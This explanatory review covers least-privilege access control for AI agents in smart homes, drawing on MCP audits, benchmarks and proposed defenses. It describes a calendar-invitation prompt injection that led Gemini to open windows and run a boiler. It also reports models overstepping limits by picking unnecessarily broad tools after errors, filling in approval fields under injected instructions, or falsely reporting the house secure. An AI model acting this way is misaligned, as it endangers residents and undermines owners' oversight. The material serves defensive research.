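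In one example from programming, a user asks an agent to comment on a specific issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to post anything on the site.

The same thing happens in a home. Suppose an agent can read, lock and unlock the front door and view the doorbell camera.

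| Request | What the agent needs | Excess during the request |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the front door locked?" | Read the lock's status | Lock, unlock, view the camera |
| "Lock the front door" | Lock | Read the status, unlock, view the camera |
| "Let in whoever is at the door if it's the plumber" | View the camera, unlock | Read the status, lock |

Unlocking is excess when the owner asks about the lock and necessary when the plumber arrives. "Granted minus needed" therefore has no fixed value at installation. It can mean either of the following:

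excess over the agent's lifetime = access granted − access that any future request will need

excess during a request = access granted − access that this request needs

An agent could use all of its permissions over its lifetime but leave many of them unused during each request. IFTTT's tokens had a milder version of this problem. They covered every rule a user might later create, but each rule stayed the same once the user had created it.

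*SkillScope*, a study of add-on skills for agents, measures whether an action is excessive for a particular request. The researchers replayed tasks with one action removed and counted that action as excess if the request had not authorized it or if the task succeeded without it. One skill produced a chart of the user's recent working sessions, but also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's network settings. When the researchers deleted the excess actions from a set of skills, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because actions that were excessive for one request were often necessary for another.

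Even a clear request may have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services, then found every set of permissions that was sufficient for each task and included none that could be removed. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's workplace services, had at least two such sets, neither of which contained the other. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Because the tasks came from the tables rather than from real users, these percentages do not measure how often agents face the problem.

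In one of Xu's Google examples, software that needs to read a database project's description can get either a permission covering 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission covering 565. Similarly, an agent that needs to check the front door might get either full access to the lock or read-only access to every device in the home. The choice depends on whether it is worse for the agent to be able to open the door or to learn more about the household.

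The right permissions are even harder to work out for a vague request such as "make the house comfortable." Christodorescu and colleagues note that software cannot safely infer them from everything the agent has read, because an attacker may have written some of it.

### Measuring excess in MCP servers

Audits of MCP servers avoid this difficulty because the servers have code that researchers can read. The audits show whether a tool has more access than its code uses, but this is only part of an agent's excess access. An agent with 20 tools, each limited to the access its code uses, would still have excess access during a request that needed only one of them.

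Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, come closest to repeating the SmartThings measurement. They searched 10,862 records of MCP servers for those that connect agents to databases using SQL, the standard database language. They found 272 and obtained the code of 254. They sorted the database permissions requested in each server's setup material, and the operations in its code, into three levels (reading, writing and administration). They counted a server as overprivileged if it requested a higher level than its code used.

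| Finding | Servers (of 254) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requested a higher level of access than the code used | 207 | 81.5% |
| Explicitly requested unrestricted access | 47 | 18.5% |
| Requested unrestricted access, but the code only read and added records | 31 | 12.2% |
| Contained working passwords or other login details | 46 | 18.1% |

One server recommended an account with full control of the database, although its code only read three tables.

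The 81.5% is not directly comparable with the 55% for SmartThings apps. The audit uses only three levels, so it misses smaller excesses, such as access to every table when the code reads one. It may also overstate the problem, because some database servers offer a tool that runs whatever query the agent writes, and those queries do not appear in the server's code. Such a server could look overprivileged even if agents regularly used its full access. The SmartThings researchers had the same difficulty with apps that received command names in web requests. The audit also measures the access that the setup material requests, and a careful owner could grant less.

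In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of servers. They downloaded 2,562 from a public directory and searched their code for functions that can access sensitive parts of a computer.

| Part of the computer | Servers (of 2,562) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System functions, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
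| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Direct use of memory | 25 | 1% |

These figures show what the servers use, so they do not measure excess privilege. A server that fetches the weather, for example, has to use the network. The excess comes from how people run the servers. Li and colleagues explain that many run directly on the user's computer, and that MCP has no built-in way to restrict what they can reach. A tool for searching documents could also copy the user's login keys. Similarly, someone who runs a thermostat server on the family computer may also be giving it access to the family's files.

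Audits of code can also miss risky functions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested an auditing tool on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. By reading the code, the tool detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because its code analysis did not support JavaScript. It detected all nine when it ran them. These results measure how well the tool works, not how common overprivilege is.

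None of these audits measured how much excess access agents have in real homes. The nearest evidence is Home Assistant's default for new servers, which gives an agent every set of tools regardless of what the owner wants it to do. Home agents therefore probably have more access than they need, but the default doesn't show how much more.

### Platform design or careless setup

On SmartThings, even careful developers usually could not avoid excess access. A database administrator, however, can create a read-only account, so much of the excess access that Ma and colleagues found resembles the unnecessary permissions that Android developers requested.

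Ma and colleagues do identify practical reasons for it. Setting up an account with limited access for each server requires coordinating the server, the database and the system that runs them, so people reuse an existing login. When several servers share a login, the database cannot distinguish between them and gives them all the same access.

The standards that agents rely on also leave gaps. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a type of operation and not the particular operation a user requested. MCP, for its part, does not specify whether a person must approve an action before a tool runs. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, looked at how developers handle this in 1,723 applications that connect language models to MCP servers:

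- 90.8% recorded at least some of what happened when the model used a tool.
- 77.2% had controls for turning servers or tools on and off.
- 37.2% made the model wait for approval before it ran a tool.

In the other applications, the model could run any enabled tool without approval. The researchers collected the applications from GitHub and used a language model to classify them, so the percentages are approximate.

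The ready-made connections between home platforms and agents do not clearly let even a careful owner allow an agent to lock a door without also allowing it to unlock the door. In this respect, home platforms resemble SmartThings more than databases. The premise that design causes excess privilege is therefore stronger for homes than for the database servers in the largest measurement.

### The calendar invitation

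An attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, is the clearest evidence that an outsider can use a home agent's excess access. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, sent a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini hidden in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user sent another ordinary message, Gemini followed the instructions using its connection to Google Home. In separate tests, it opened the windows, turned on the boiler and turned on the lights. The researchers used their own accounts and a home they controlled.

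The user did not have to install anything or follow a link. The attacker needed the user's email address, and the user's calendar settings had to allow the invitation to appear.

Gemini needed to read the calendar to answer a question about it. It didn't need control of the windows for that request, even though the same user might ask it to open a window an hour later. Gemini was a confused deputy, like the alarm panel on SmartThings.

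Google had already tried to keep Gemini's functions apart. Separate agents handled the calendar and the home, and only a central model could start them. But the calendar agent passed its results, including the attacker's instructions, to the central model. Limiting the calendar agent to the calendar did not help, because the central model could also control the home.

The researchers rated each attack by combining its worst effect with how easy it is to carry out, using a method adapted from a car-security standard.

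| Effect | Safety impact | Privacy impact | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Critical |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | High |
| Turning on the lights | Moderate | Negligible | High |

Opening the windows received the highest rating because someone could photograph the residents. The danger of burglary alone would have made the rating "very high". The researchers also rated these attacks "very likely", based on how easy they were rather than how often they happened. Anyone with a laptop and moderate computer skills could prepare one in under a day. The study covered 14 attacks, most of them on data and accounts rather than appliances. The researchers report that 73% posed a high to critical risk, but their individual ratings give 10 of 14, or 71%.

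The researchers reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's statement, which it sent them that June, called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Google also said that it had made fixing them a priority and had introduced several defenses for all users before the paper appeared:

- Gemini asked for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions.
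- It handled web links more strictly.
- Additional software looked for injected instructions.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that a set of defenses they recommended would reduce the risk to medium for the windows and low for the boiler and lights. They based this estimate on their judgement of how much harder the attacks would become. They do not report repeating the attacks against Google's new defenses.

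Later evidence from homes is limited. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process video and sound could tell a real command from a television, a conversation or text on a screen. The researchers acted out 17 scenes in a home. The right response was to act in three of them and do nothing in the other 14.

| Setup | Acted when it should not have | Acted when it should have |
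|---|---|---|
| Vision model with minimal information | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the sound | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Several models, with one choosing between their decisions | 1 of 14 | 1 of 3 |

These models rarely obeyed the wrong source, but they also ignored nearly every situation that called for action. In one scene, a person had really fallen, and every setup that used a language model failed to raise the alarm. The test was very small and used versions of the open model Qwen. It did not include Gemini or instructions planted in a calendar, so it does not show whether the 2025 attack would still work.

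The Gemini attack showed that injected text can move physical objects in a home. The harm depends on which devices the owner has connected. Someone can easily turn a light back off, but an open window may let in a burglar before anyone notices.

### Choosing stronger tools without an attacker

An agent may also use its excess access when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks in fields such as business, coding, databases and healthcare. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three of which had broader powers than the task needed. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that only read calendars, or with one that also reached the user's email and files.

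The researchers made the narrower tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Each agent had up to five turns and failed the test if it used a broad tool before trying all the narrower ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The table also gives results for infrastructure tasks, the category closest to a smart home because it includes connected devices along with cloud services and security.

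| Model | All tasks | Infrastructure tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Under 10% | 14.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Under 10% | 7.1% |

Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

This could matter in homes, where devices often disconnect. If a tool for locking the door returns an error, an agent might use Home Assistant's "Call action" instead, which can lock the door but also do almost anything else. A mistake or an injected instruction could then do more damage.

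The test was also harsher than most ordinary use. The narrow tools were always sufficient, but the agents had to keep trying them after repeated errors. Some people would think it reasonable to try a different kind of tool after two failures.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of unnecessarily broad tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models. One model's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's use of them fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Instructing models to prefer narrow tools worked better, but was less effective once the tools started failing.

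The researchers then trained models to choose narrow tools. They first showed the models examples that compared the tools' powers and distinguished a temporary error from a real limitation. Next, the models practiced on new tasks, with the highest reward for finishing with narrow tools and the largest penalty for using a broad tool without trying a narrow one. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose unnecessarily powerful tools in 64.9% of tasks. After training, it still did so in 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The test tasks followed the same design as the training tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

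*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates among more capable models. Its benchmark covers email, online shopping and computer files. In one part, a model chose one of 20 skills for each request. In the other, the model received a skill and a document stating the skill's limits, and chose from at least 56 tools.

| Test | Requests | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
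| Choosing a skill | 600 | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Choosing tools for an assigned skill | 1,543 | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) | 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |

These failures include requests for which a model gave no usable answer. Without those, the ten models chose excessive tools for 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. The scoring was strict because it counted any tool outside the reference answer as excessive, even if the tool could do little harm.

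The failure rate depended heavily on how the request was worded. When a request made the necessary access clear, the models chose a skill with more access than necessary or gave no usable answer 3.3% to 16.7% of the time. When a broader tool was more convenient because it required fewer details, they failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests. The document stated the skill's limits in plain language, but the models often did not follow them.

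FORTIS made the broad tools tempting, and ToolPrivBench made the narrow tools fail. Their percentages therefore depend heavily on the test and poorly predict how often a given model would overreach in a home. Developers have also released newer models since both studies.

Neither benchmark has a set of household tasks. *SMH-Bench* (2026) compares benchmarks for smart-home agents by features such as device queries, automations, conversation and memory of the user's preferences, but it doesn't list choosing the narrowest sufficient tool as a feature. The evidence that agents overreach without an attacker therefore comes almost entirely from outside the home, though the behavior doesn't seem specific to offices.

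### The case for broad access

People want a home agent so that they do not have to predict every request. An agent that can reach only three lights cannot help when the heating fails. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's narrower interface partly because they wanted their repair agents to have "greater autonomy". On this view, broad access is not excessive, because an agent needs it to handle requests that nobody predicted.

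This objection holds over an agent's lifetime, because no device is clearly unnecessary if the owner might one day ask the agent to control any device in the house. But it does not justify giving the agent all that access during every request. Gemini could have permission to open windows when the owner asks for that, and not have it while reading out the calendar. The objection is also stronger for everyday controls than for administrative tools, which many owners may never ask an agent to use.

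An agent with narrow access may fail at an urgent task or interrupt the owner to ask for a missing permission. *SkillScope*'s experiment with deleted actions shows how much usefulness a crude restriction can remove. However, the owner loses nothing by withholding control of the door from an agent that only counts laundry loads.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Some results support the idea that a sufficiently capable model might hold broad access but use only what each request needs. Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose an unnecessarily broad tool in at most 7.1% of tasks in any ToolPrivBench category. When Xu had six leading models choose from lists containing both minimal and larger permissions, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

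Models appear to do much worse when they have to notice the issue themselves. Xu's models chose from a list of permissions, whereas the FORTIS models read ordinary descriptions of skills and tools, with no labels showing how powerful each one was. Greater capability did not always help, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all eight kinds of request FORTIS tested.

Xu also found that picking a minimal permission is not always enough. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk, including the number of operations allowed and the number that could change something.

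Good judgement is also less useful against an attacker than against ordinary mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Someone who can send one calendar invitation can send a hundred with different wording. In a prompt injection, the attacker also tries to change the judgement that is supposed to protect the owner. A better model reduces the risk, but its access still determines how much damage a successful attack can do.

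### Banning a few dangerous actions

Another response is to let agents do almost anything except a few dangerous things, as Google does by stopping them from unlocking doors. This is simple and requires no decisions from the owner. If the platform enforces the ban, it works even when an attacker has misled the model, so it is more reliable than the model's judgement for the actions it covers.

It is hard to decide which operations to include. A ban on unlocking doors would not have covered the boiler or stopped Gemini from opening the windows, which the researchers rated as a critical risk. The security experts in the Tyche study put 26 smart-home operations in the high-risk group, and ordinary users put far more there. A list that long would block much of what people want an agent to do.

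Bans also work poorly for reading data, because blocking an agent from everything that could reveal when the house is empty would prevent it from answering many ordinary questions.

Even a well-chosen ban sets only an outer limit on what an agent may do. *Beyond OAuth* gives the example of an agent with a spending limit of $500 per payment, which does not make it acceptable to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. In a home, a ban on unlocking would still allow an agent to turn off the heating when the owner had asked only for the temperature.

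## Limiting an agent to what its task needs

Granting an agent access for a single request can limit it much more tightly than banning a few dangerous actions, because the ban stays the same whatever the owner asks for.

### An illustrative home at night

A home has 12 devices, and every evening the owner tells an agent to "get the house ready for the night". That takes ten commands: lock both doors, close the garage door and the bedroom window, turn off the hall and living-room lights, dim the bedroom light to 20%, set the thermostat to 62°F, turn off the oven and arm the alarm.

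The owner could grant access in any of these ways:

- Whole home: every operation on every device.
- Selected devices: every operation on the ten devices that the request involves, which leaves out the camera and the speaker.
- Risk levels: the same ten devices without their high-risk operations, as in Tyche. The example counts as high risk unlocking or opening an entrance, changing PIN codes, disarming the alarm, turning on the oven, and reading whether an entrance or the alarm is secure.
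- This task: the ten commands with their values fixed, once each, within ten minutes.

| Devices | Operations on each device | Whole home | Selected devices | Risk levels | This task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two door locks | Lock, unlock, read status, add PIN code, delete PIN code | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Three lights | On, off, set brightness, read status | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Thermostat | Set temperature, change mode, read temperature | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
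| Oven | On, off, read status | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Garage door | Open, close, read status | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom window | Open, close, read status | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | Arm, disarm, read status | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Doorbell camera | View video, on, off | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker | Play, stop, set volume | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 37 | 22 | 10 |

Selecting devices removes only six operations, because a bedtime routine involves most of the house. The task grant in the last column is also narrower than its total suggests, because it allows setting the temperature only to 62°F, while the other columns allow any temperature.

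Suppose the agent checks the owner's calendar for an early appointment before starting its task, and a stranger's invitation contains a hostile instruction to open up the house. If the agent obeys, the damage depends on which permissions it was granted.

| Grant | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|
| Whole home | Unlock the doors, open the garage and window, disarm the alarm, add a PIN code, turn on the oven, view the camera |
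| Selected devices | All of that except view the camera |
| Risk levels | Turn the heating up or off, switch the lights on and off |
| This task | Run the ten commands at a bad moment, or leave some of them out |

Risk levels block every direct way of letting a burglar in, but the agent might still do it indirectly by turning up the heating if the house has an automation that opens the window when it gets hot. The task grant prevents this too, and it expires after ten minutes, while the other grants would still be available to the next hostile message.

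The task grant is clearly the safest, but a person or a program has to turn a vague request into those ten commands and then enforce the list. Researchers have proposed several ways to do parts of this.

### Filtering tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent has at each step of a task. Before the agent is deployed, the system finds the agent's tools, tests what each one does and labels it. By default, it treats read-only tools as low risk and tools that change something as high risk.

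While the agent works, the system handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls.
2. If all the proposed tools are low risk, the agent gets every low-risk tool. If all are high risk, it gets only those it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, it gets the low-risk tools and has to wait for the others.
3. A language model judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the request and the progress so far. It does not see the agent's reasoning.
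4. After the step, another model updates the summary.

In the night example, this filter alone would not stop the agent from unlocking the door. If the hostile message led the agent to propose only `unlock`, the filter would make that tool available. The door would then stay locked only if the judge rejected the call because unlocking isn't part of a bedtime routine. The summary draws on the tools' output, so hostile text could in principle reach the judge too.

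The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing injected instructions. The system reduced successful attacks more than the benchmark's four built-in defenses did, and the protected agent completed more tasks than an unprotected one. Removing the judge let more attacks succeed. With the protection, the agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

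A language model assigns the risk labels, and an operator can change them. The default labels suit an office better than a home. The example house has 11 read-only operations, including viewing the doorbell camera and checking the locks, and the defaults would label them all low risk. A hostile message could then make the agent find out whether anyone was home.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes a stricter filter that hides a high-risk tool from the agent until there is trusted evidence that someone has authorized its use. It does this because an injected instruction or a mistaken plan can trigger any tool the agent can see. For example, an agent could see the unlock tool only after the owner had approved letting in a plumber.

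### Deriving permissions from the request

*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a design in which each service works out from the owner's request which calls it should receive, instead of trusting the agent. The owner signs the text of the request, and the signed text goes to every service involved. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from that program the exact calls the service should expect. The service runs any call that matches and asks the owner about any that doesn't.

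In the example, the thermostat company would expect a command to set 62°F. If a hostile message led the agent to request 90°F instead, the owner would see a question about that specific change. The translating model reads only the signed request and the list of tools, so the calendar invitation could not influence it.

An owner's instruction may depend on a value that isn't known in advance, as in "If it's below freezing, set the heating to 64°F." The weather service would sign its reading and state where the value came from. The thermostat company could then check the signature and the condition before accepting the command, much as an oven company checks a signed smoke event under rule-specific tokens.

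The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount, using a different tool or skipping a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Improper calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to state every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

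The other 29 original tasks left out details or told the agent to look them up, so PAuth asked the user. "Get the house ready for the night" is vaguer than most of the test's tasks, since it names no device. PAuth would probably work only if the agent first expanded the request into the ten commands and the owner approved them. A hostile message that reached the agent before then could add an eleventh command, and the owner would have to notice it.

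A service that mistranslates a request will usually ask an unnecessary question. The researchers argue that it is very unlikely to approve a harmful call by accident, because the mistranslated program would have to match the call's exact account number, amount or date. This argument is weaker in a home because a lock has only a few commands, so a mistranslation is much more likely to produce a dangerous one.

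PAuth also shows the full request to every service that takes part, so the oven company would learn when the family goes to bed and how it sets the alarm. Translating a task cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038, depending on the model, which is affordable for a nightly routine.

### Checking each call against a list of permissions

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) separates enforcing permissions from choosing which to grant. In this system, a permission combines a resource with an action, and resources form a tree. A calendar's tree, for example, divides years into months and months into days, so permission to read June covers every day in June.

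Each application supplies a function that takes a call and its argument values and returns the permissions that call needs. The system blocks the call if the user has not granted all of them. A home platform could divide a house into rooms and devices and define `lock` and `unlock` as separate actions. The owner could then grant the agent only `lock` on the front door, and the system would refuse `unlock` however the agent phrased the request.

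The researchers demonstrated the system with a game and with a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. These demonstrations show that the checks work but do not measure how often the system would block useful actions or miss harmful ones.

The application's developer normally writes the function that maps calls to permissions. If the function requires too many permissions for a call, the system blocks legitimate actions, and if it requires too few, the agent gets access that the user did not intend. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions the main practical limitation of their design. For example, a careless lock company could map every lock command to a general `write` action, which would recreate the problem with `capability.lock`.

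The user chooses the permissions, with or without help from a language model. In one mode, which the researchers call "YOLO" and describe as insecure, the model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. The permission system would then offer no protection against the hostile calendar invitation.

The system could limit the night agent to the right devices and actions, but it could not fully reproduce the task grant. Permissions last until someone removes them, and they do not yet support conditions such as a maximum amount. A permission also covers anything the developer later adds beneath its part of the tree, such as a new PIN-code feature for a door.

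### Tracking where data came from

An agent can also follow a rule that text from strangers must never determine which actions it takes. This resembles the remedy that Rajani and colleagues proposed for confused deputies. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents with a system called CaMeL, which uses one language model to plan actions and another to process untrusted material. CaMeL also tracks data from untrusted sources and restricts which tools may use it.

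In the night example, the planning model would receive the owner's request but not the invitation. The second model would read the calendar and could return only a value, such as the time of tomorrow's first appointment. The invitation could not add an unlock command to the plan, but it could still supply a false time, and the heating might then come on at three in the morning.

In a comparison by Betser and colleagues, CaMeL allowed few attacks but also completed few tasks. CaMeL and another defense took roughly three to nine times as long as an unprotected agent. The comparison is only a rough guide because the researchers took these results from the rival systems' own papers and were promoting a competing design.

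Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules in advance. A rule that lets calendar data influence the thermostat but not the locks would suit this house, though another household might want the door to unlock when a guest on the calendar arrives.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a home to show why this kind of tracking matters. The agent in its example reads messages that guests leave for the owner and can also open the front door. The researchers got past two existing defenses, one that trained the model to resist injected instructions and another that kept each tool separate, with its own language model.

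SEAgent, the researchers' own system, labels each agent, tool and database and records how information moves between them. Its rules can block an action, allow it or require the user's approval. For example, a rule could require the owner's approval to open the door after the agent has read a guest's message. None of the attacks in the researchers' benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

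An agent's memory can also carry a hostile instruction from one task to the next. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the information it needs and deleting it afterwards. A temporary night agent would not need to know the family's vacation dates, and any instruction it picked up from the calendar would be deleted along with the agent.

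### Showing the agent how powerful its tools are

These systems restrict an agent from outside. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether agents would limit their own tool choices when shown how powerful each tool was, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench tasks and added a label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", to each tool's description.

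The labels reduced how often models used a broad tool before trying all the narrower ones. The largest reduction was 19.3 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows how that model did with the labels, with an instruction to follow least privilege, and with both.

| What the model received | Used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones | Used a broad tool at any point | Finished without a broad tool |
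|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With the labels alone, the model mostly delayed using a broad tool. In one task, it tried all three narrow tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used a broad one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool successfully. Three other models also mostly delayed using a broad tool when they had only the labels.

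The effect depended on what the labels said. When the researchers instead added each tool's typical response time, no model used broad tools too early significantly less often, and two did so significantly more often. Combining labels with instructions did not always give the best result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 30.0% of tasks without a broad tool with only the instruction, and 20.0% with both. It often stopped and reported the errors, which counted as not finishing even though that can be the safer choice.

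Parkinson and colleagues call the labels a complement to enforcement because a model can ignore them. Even in the best configuration, Qwen3.5-397B used a broad tool in 39.3% of tasks. Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers replaced 30% of the numbers in the labels with random ones, two small models still responded to the labels almost as strongly. The result is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it also suggests that an attacker who could edit the labels might steer an agent toward a dangerous tool.

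In a home, labels might discourage an agent from using Home Assistant's "Call action" when the ordinary lock tool fails. They would offer little protection if the agent had already accepted the stranger's instruction in the calendar invitation as its task.

### Letting access grow at a price

A fixed set of permissions can be too narrow for a task that changes along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting an agent start with a small set of permissions and request others within limits its owner has set. Each extra permission is temporary and uses part of a budget that refills over time. The service that issues permissions keeps the budget and enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent ignores how much of the budget each permission uses.

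The price per minute is:

price = stiffness × sum of (power × hardening) over the extra permissions held

Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Hardening starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. Stiffness rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, a single session can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate or change things outside the agent. Stiffness is 1.5 when the agent holds one of these and 3 when it holds two, and the issuer always refuses the third.

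The night routine shows how this could work, using numbers from the paper's example. Suppose the agent has not read the calendar and needs ten write permissions. The first uses 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 units of budget per minute, and each further request raises hardening by about 0.25. If the agent keeps every permission, the eighth further request would bring the total to 67.5 units per minute. The issuer requires enough budget for ten minutes, or 675 units, but only 600 are available, so it would ask the owner. An agent that returned each permission after using it could finish the routine without interruption.

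The design works badly if the agent reads the calendar first. The calendar contains both private appointments and invitations from strangers, so reading it gives the agent two parts of the forbidden combination. The issuer would then refuse every command that changes something in the home, including locking the doors. The researchers acknowledge that their rule can block legitimate work and suggest letting the owner approve exceptions.

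They illustrated the design with a simulated coding assistant that received a hostile message with instructions to collect and publish private code. The rule against the forbidden combination stopped the assistant from publishing anything. Under the budget, it had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the issuer withdrew that access. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to make the design clear, so the simulation does not show how well the system would work in practice.

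The budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but an agent needs only a second to unlock a door. The researchers therefore recommend banning irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. In their study of tool labels, they made costs visible but did not enforce a budget, so it is still unknown whether doing both would help.

### Refusals and prompts

Every narrow grant will sometimes block something useful. The task grant in the example doesn't include permission to read a device's status, so the agent could send the back door a lock command but couldn't check that it had locked. Letting the agent check the locks, garage, window and alarm would add five operations, for a total of 15. An attacker could then also use a hostile message to find out which entrances were open.

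Some defenses block much more than that. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the system that kept each tool separate reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate activity in tasks that used several tools. A homeowner whose agent fails to close the garage one night in five would probably give it broader access or stop using it.

Asking the owner avoids some wrongful refusals but leads to more prompts. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in 25 open-source applications that connect to MCP tools that can delete data, send messages, spend money or run commands. By default, 60.7% of the combinations of application and dangerous tool required no human approval.

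| Default setting | Dangerous tools that ran without approval | Tools judged not dangerous that still caused a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| As the applications came | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Prompt unless the tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |

The stricter setting would catch most dangerous tools but also interrupt people for most of the harmless ones in the sample, and people may then stop reading the prompts. One maker of a coding agent reported that its users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. Some tools have a confirmation field that the model can fill in itself, which provides no human check. In tests by Yao and colleagues, models following an injected instruction filled in such a field even when the instruction did not mention it.

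The night routine would need ten prompts every evening if the owner had to approve each command. It would be easier to approve the whole list once and save it, but a saved list with fixed values is almost the same as an ordinary automation, which needs no language model. An agent is most useful when the routine changes from night to night, and the owner would have to approve those changes.

### Devices with no narrow operation

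A permission cannot separate operations that a device or its service combines into one command. Many garage-door openers have one command that, like a wall button, opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. An agent with permission to "close the garage" could therefore also open it by sending the command when the door was already closed.

Software between the agent and the opener could check the door's position and press the button only when the door was open. The same kind of attenuation could separate permission to lock a door from permission to unlock it. *Beyond OAuth* suggests a similar intermediary for services that have not adopted PAuth. Like the proxy proposed for services connected to IFTTT, this intermediary would hold broad access and need strong protection.

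### Harm within a correct grant

An agent can also do harm within a perfectly chosen grant. In the night example, it could lock the back door while someone was in the garden, or arm the alarm while a child was still downstairs. Both commands are on the list with permitted values, and the agent could run them within the ten minutes. Sharma and Grossman say that access control can ensure that an agent stays within its permissions, but not that it takes the correct action.

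Readings that are harmless on their own can also be revealing together, for example by showing when the house is usually empty. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, drew on 89 sources and identified limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. Grants that expire help only if neither the agent nor anyone who receives its data keeps what the agent learned.

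A permission system cannot make an agent use the permissions it has. A hostile message could tell the agent to skip locking the back door and report that the house was secure, and none of the four grants would prevent this. To detect the false report, the owner would need confirmation from the lock itself.
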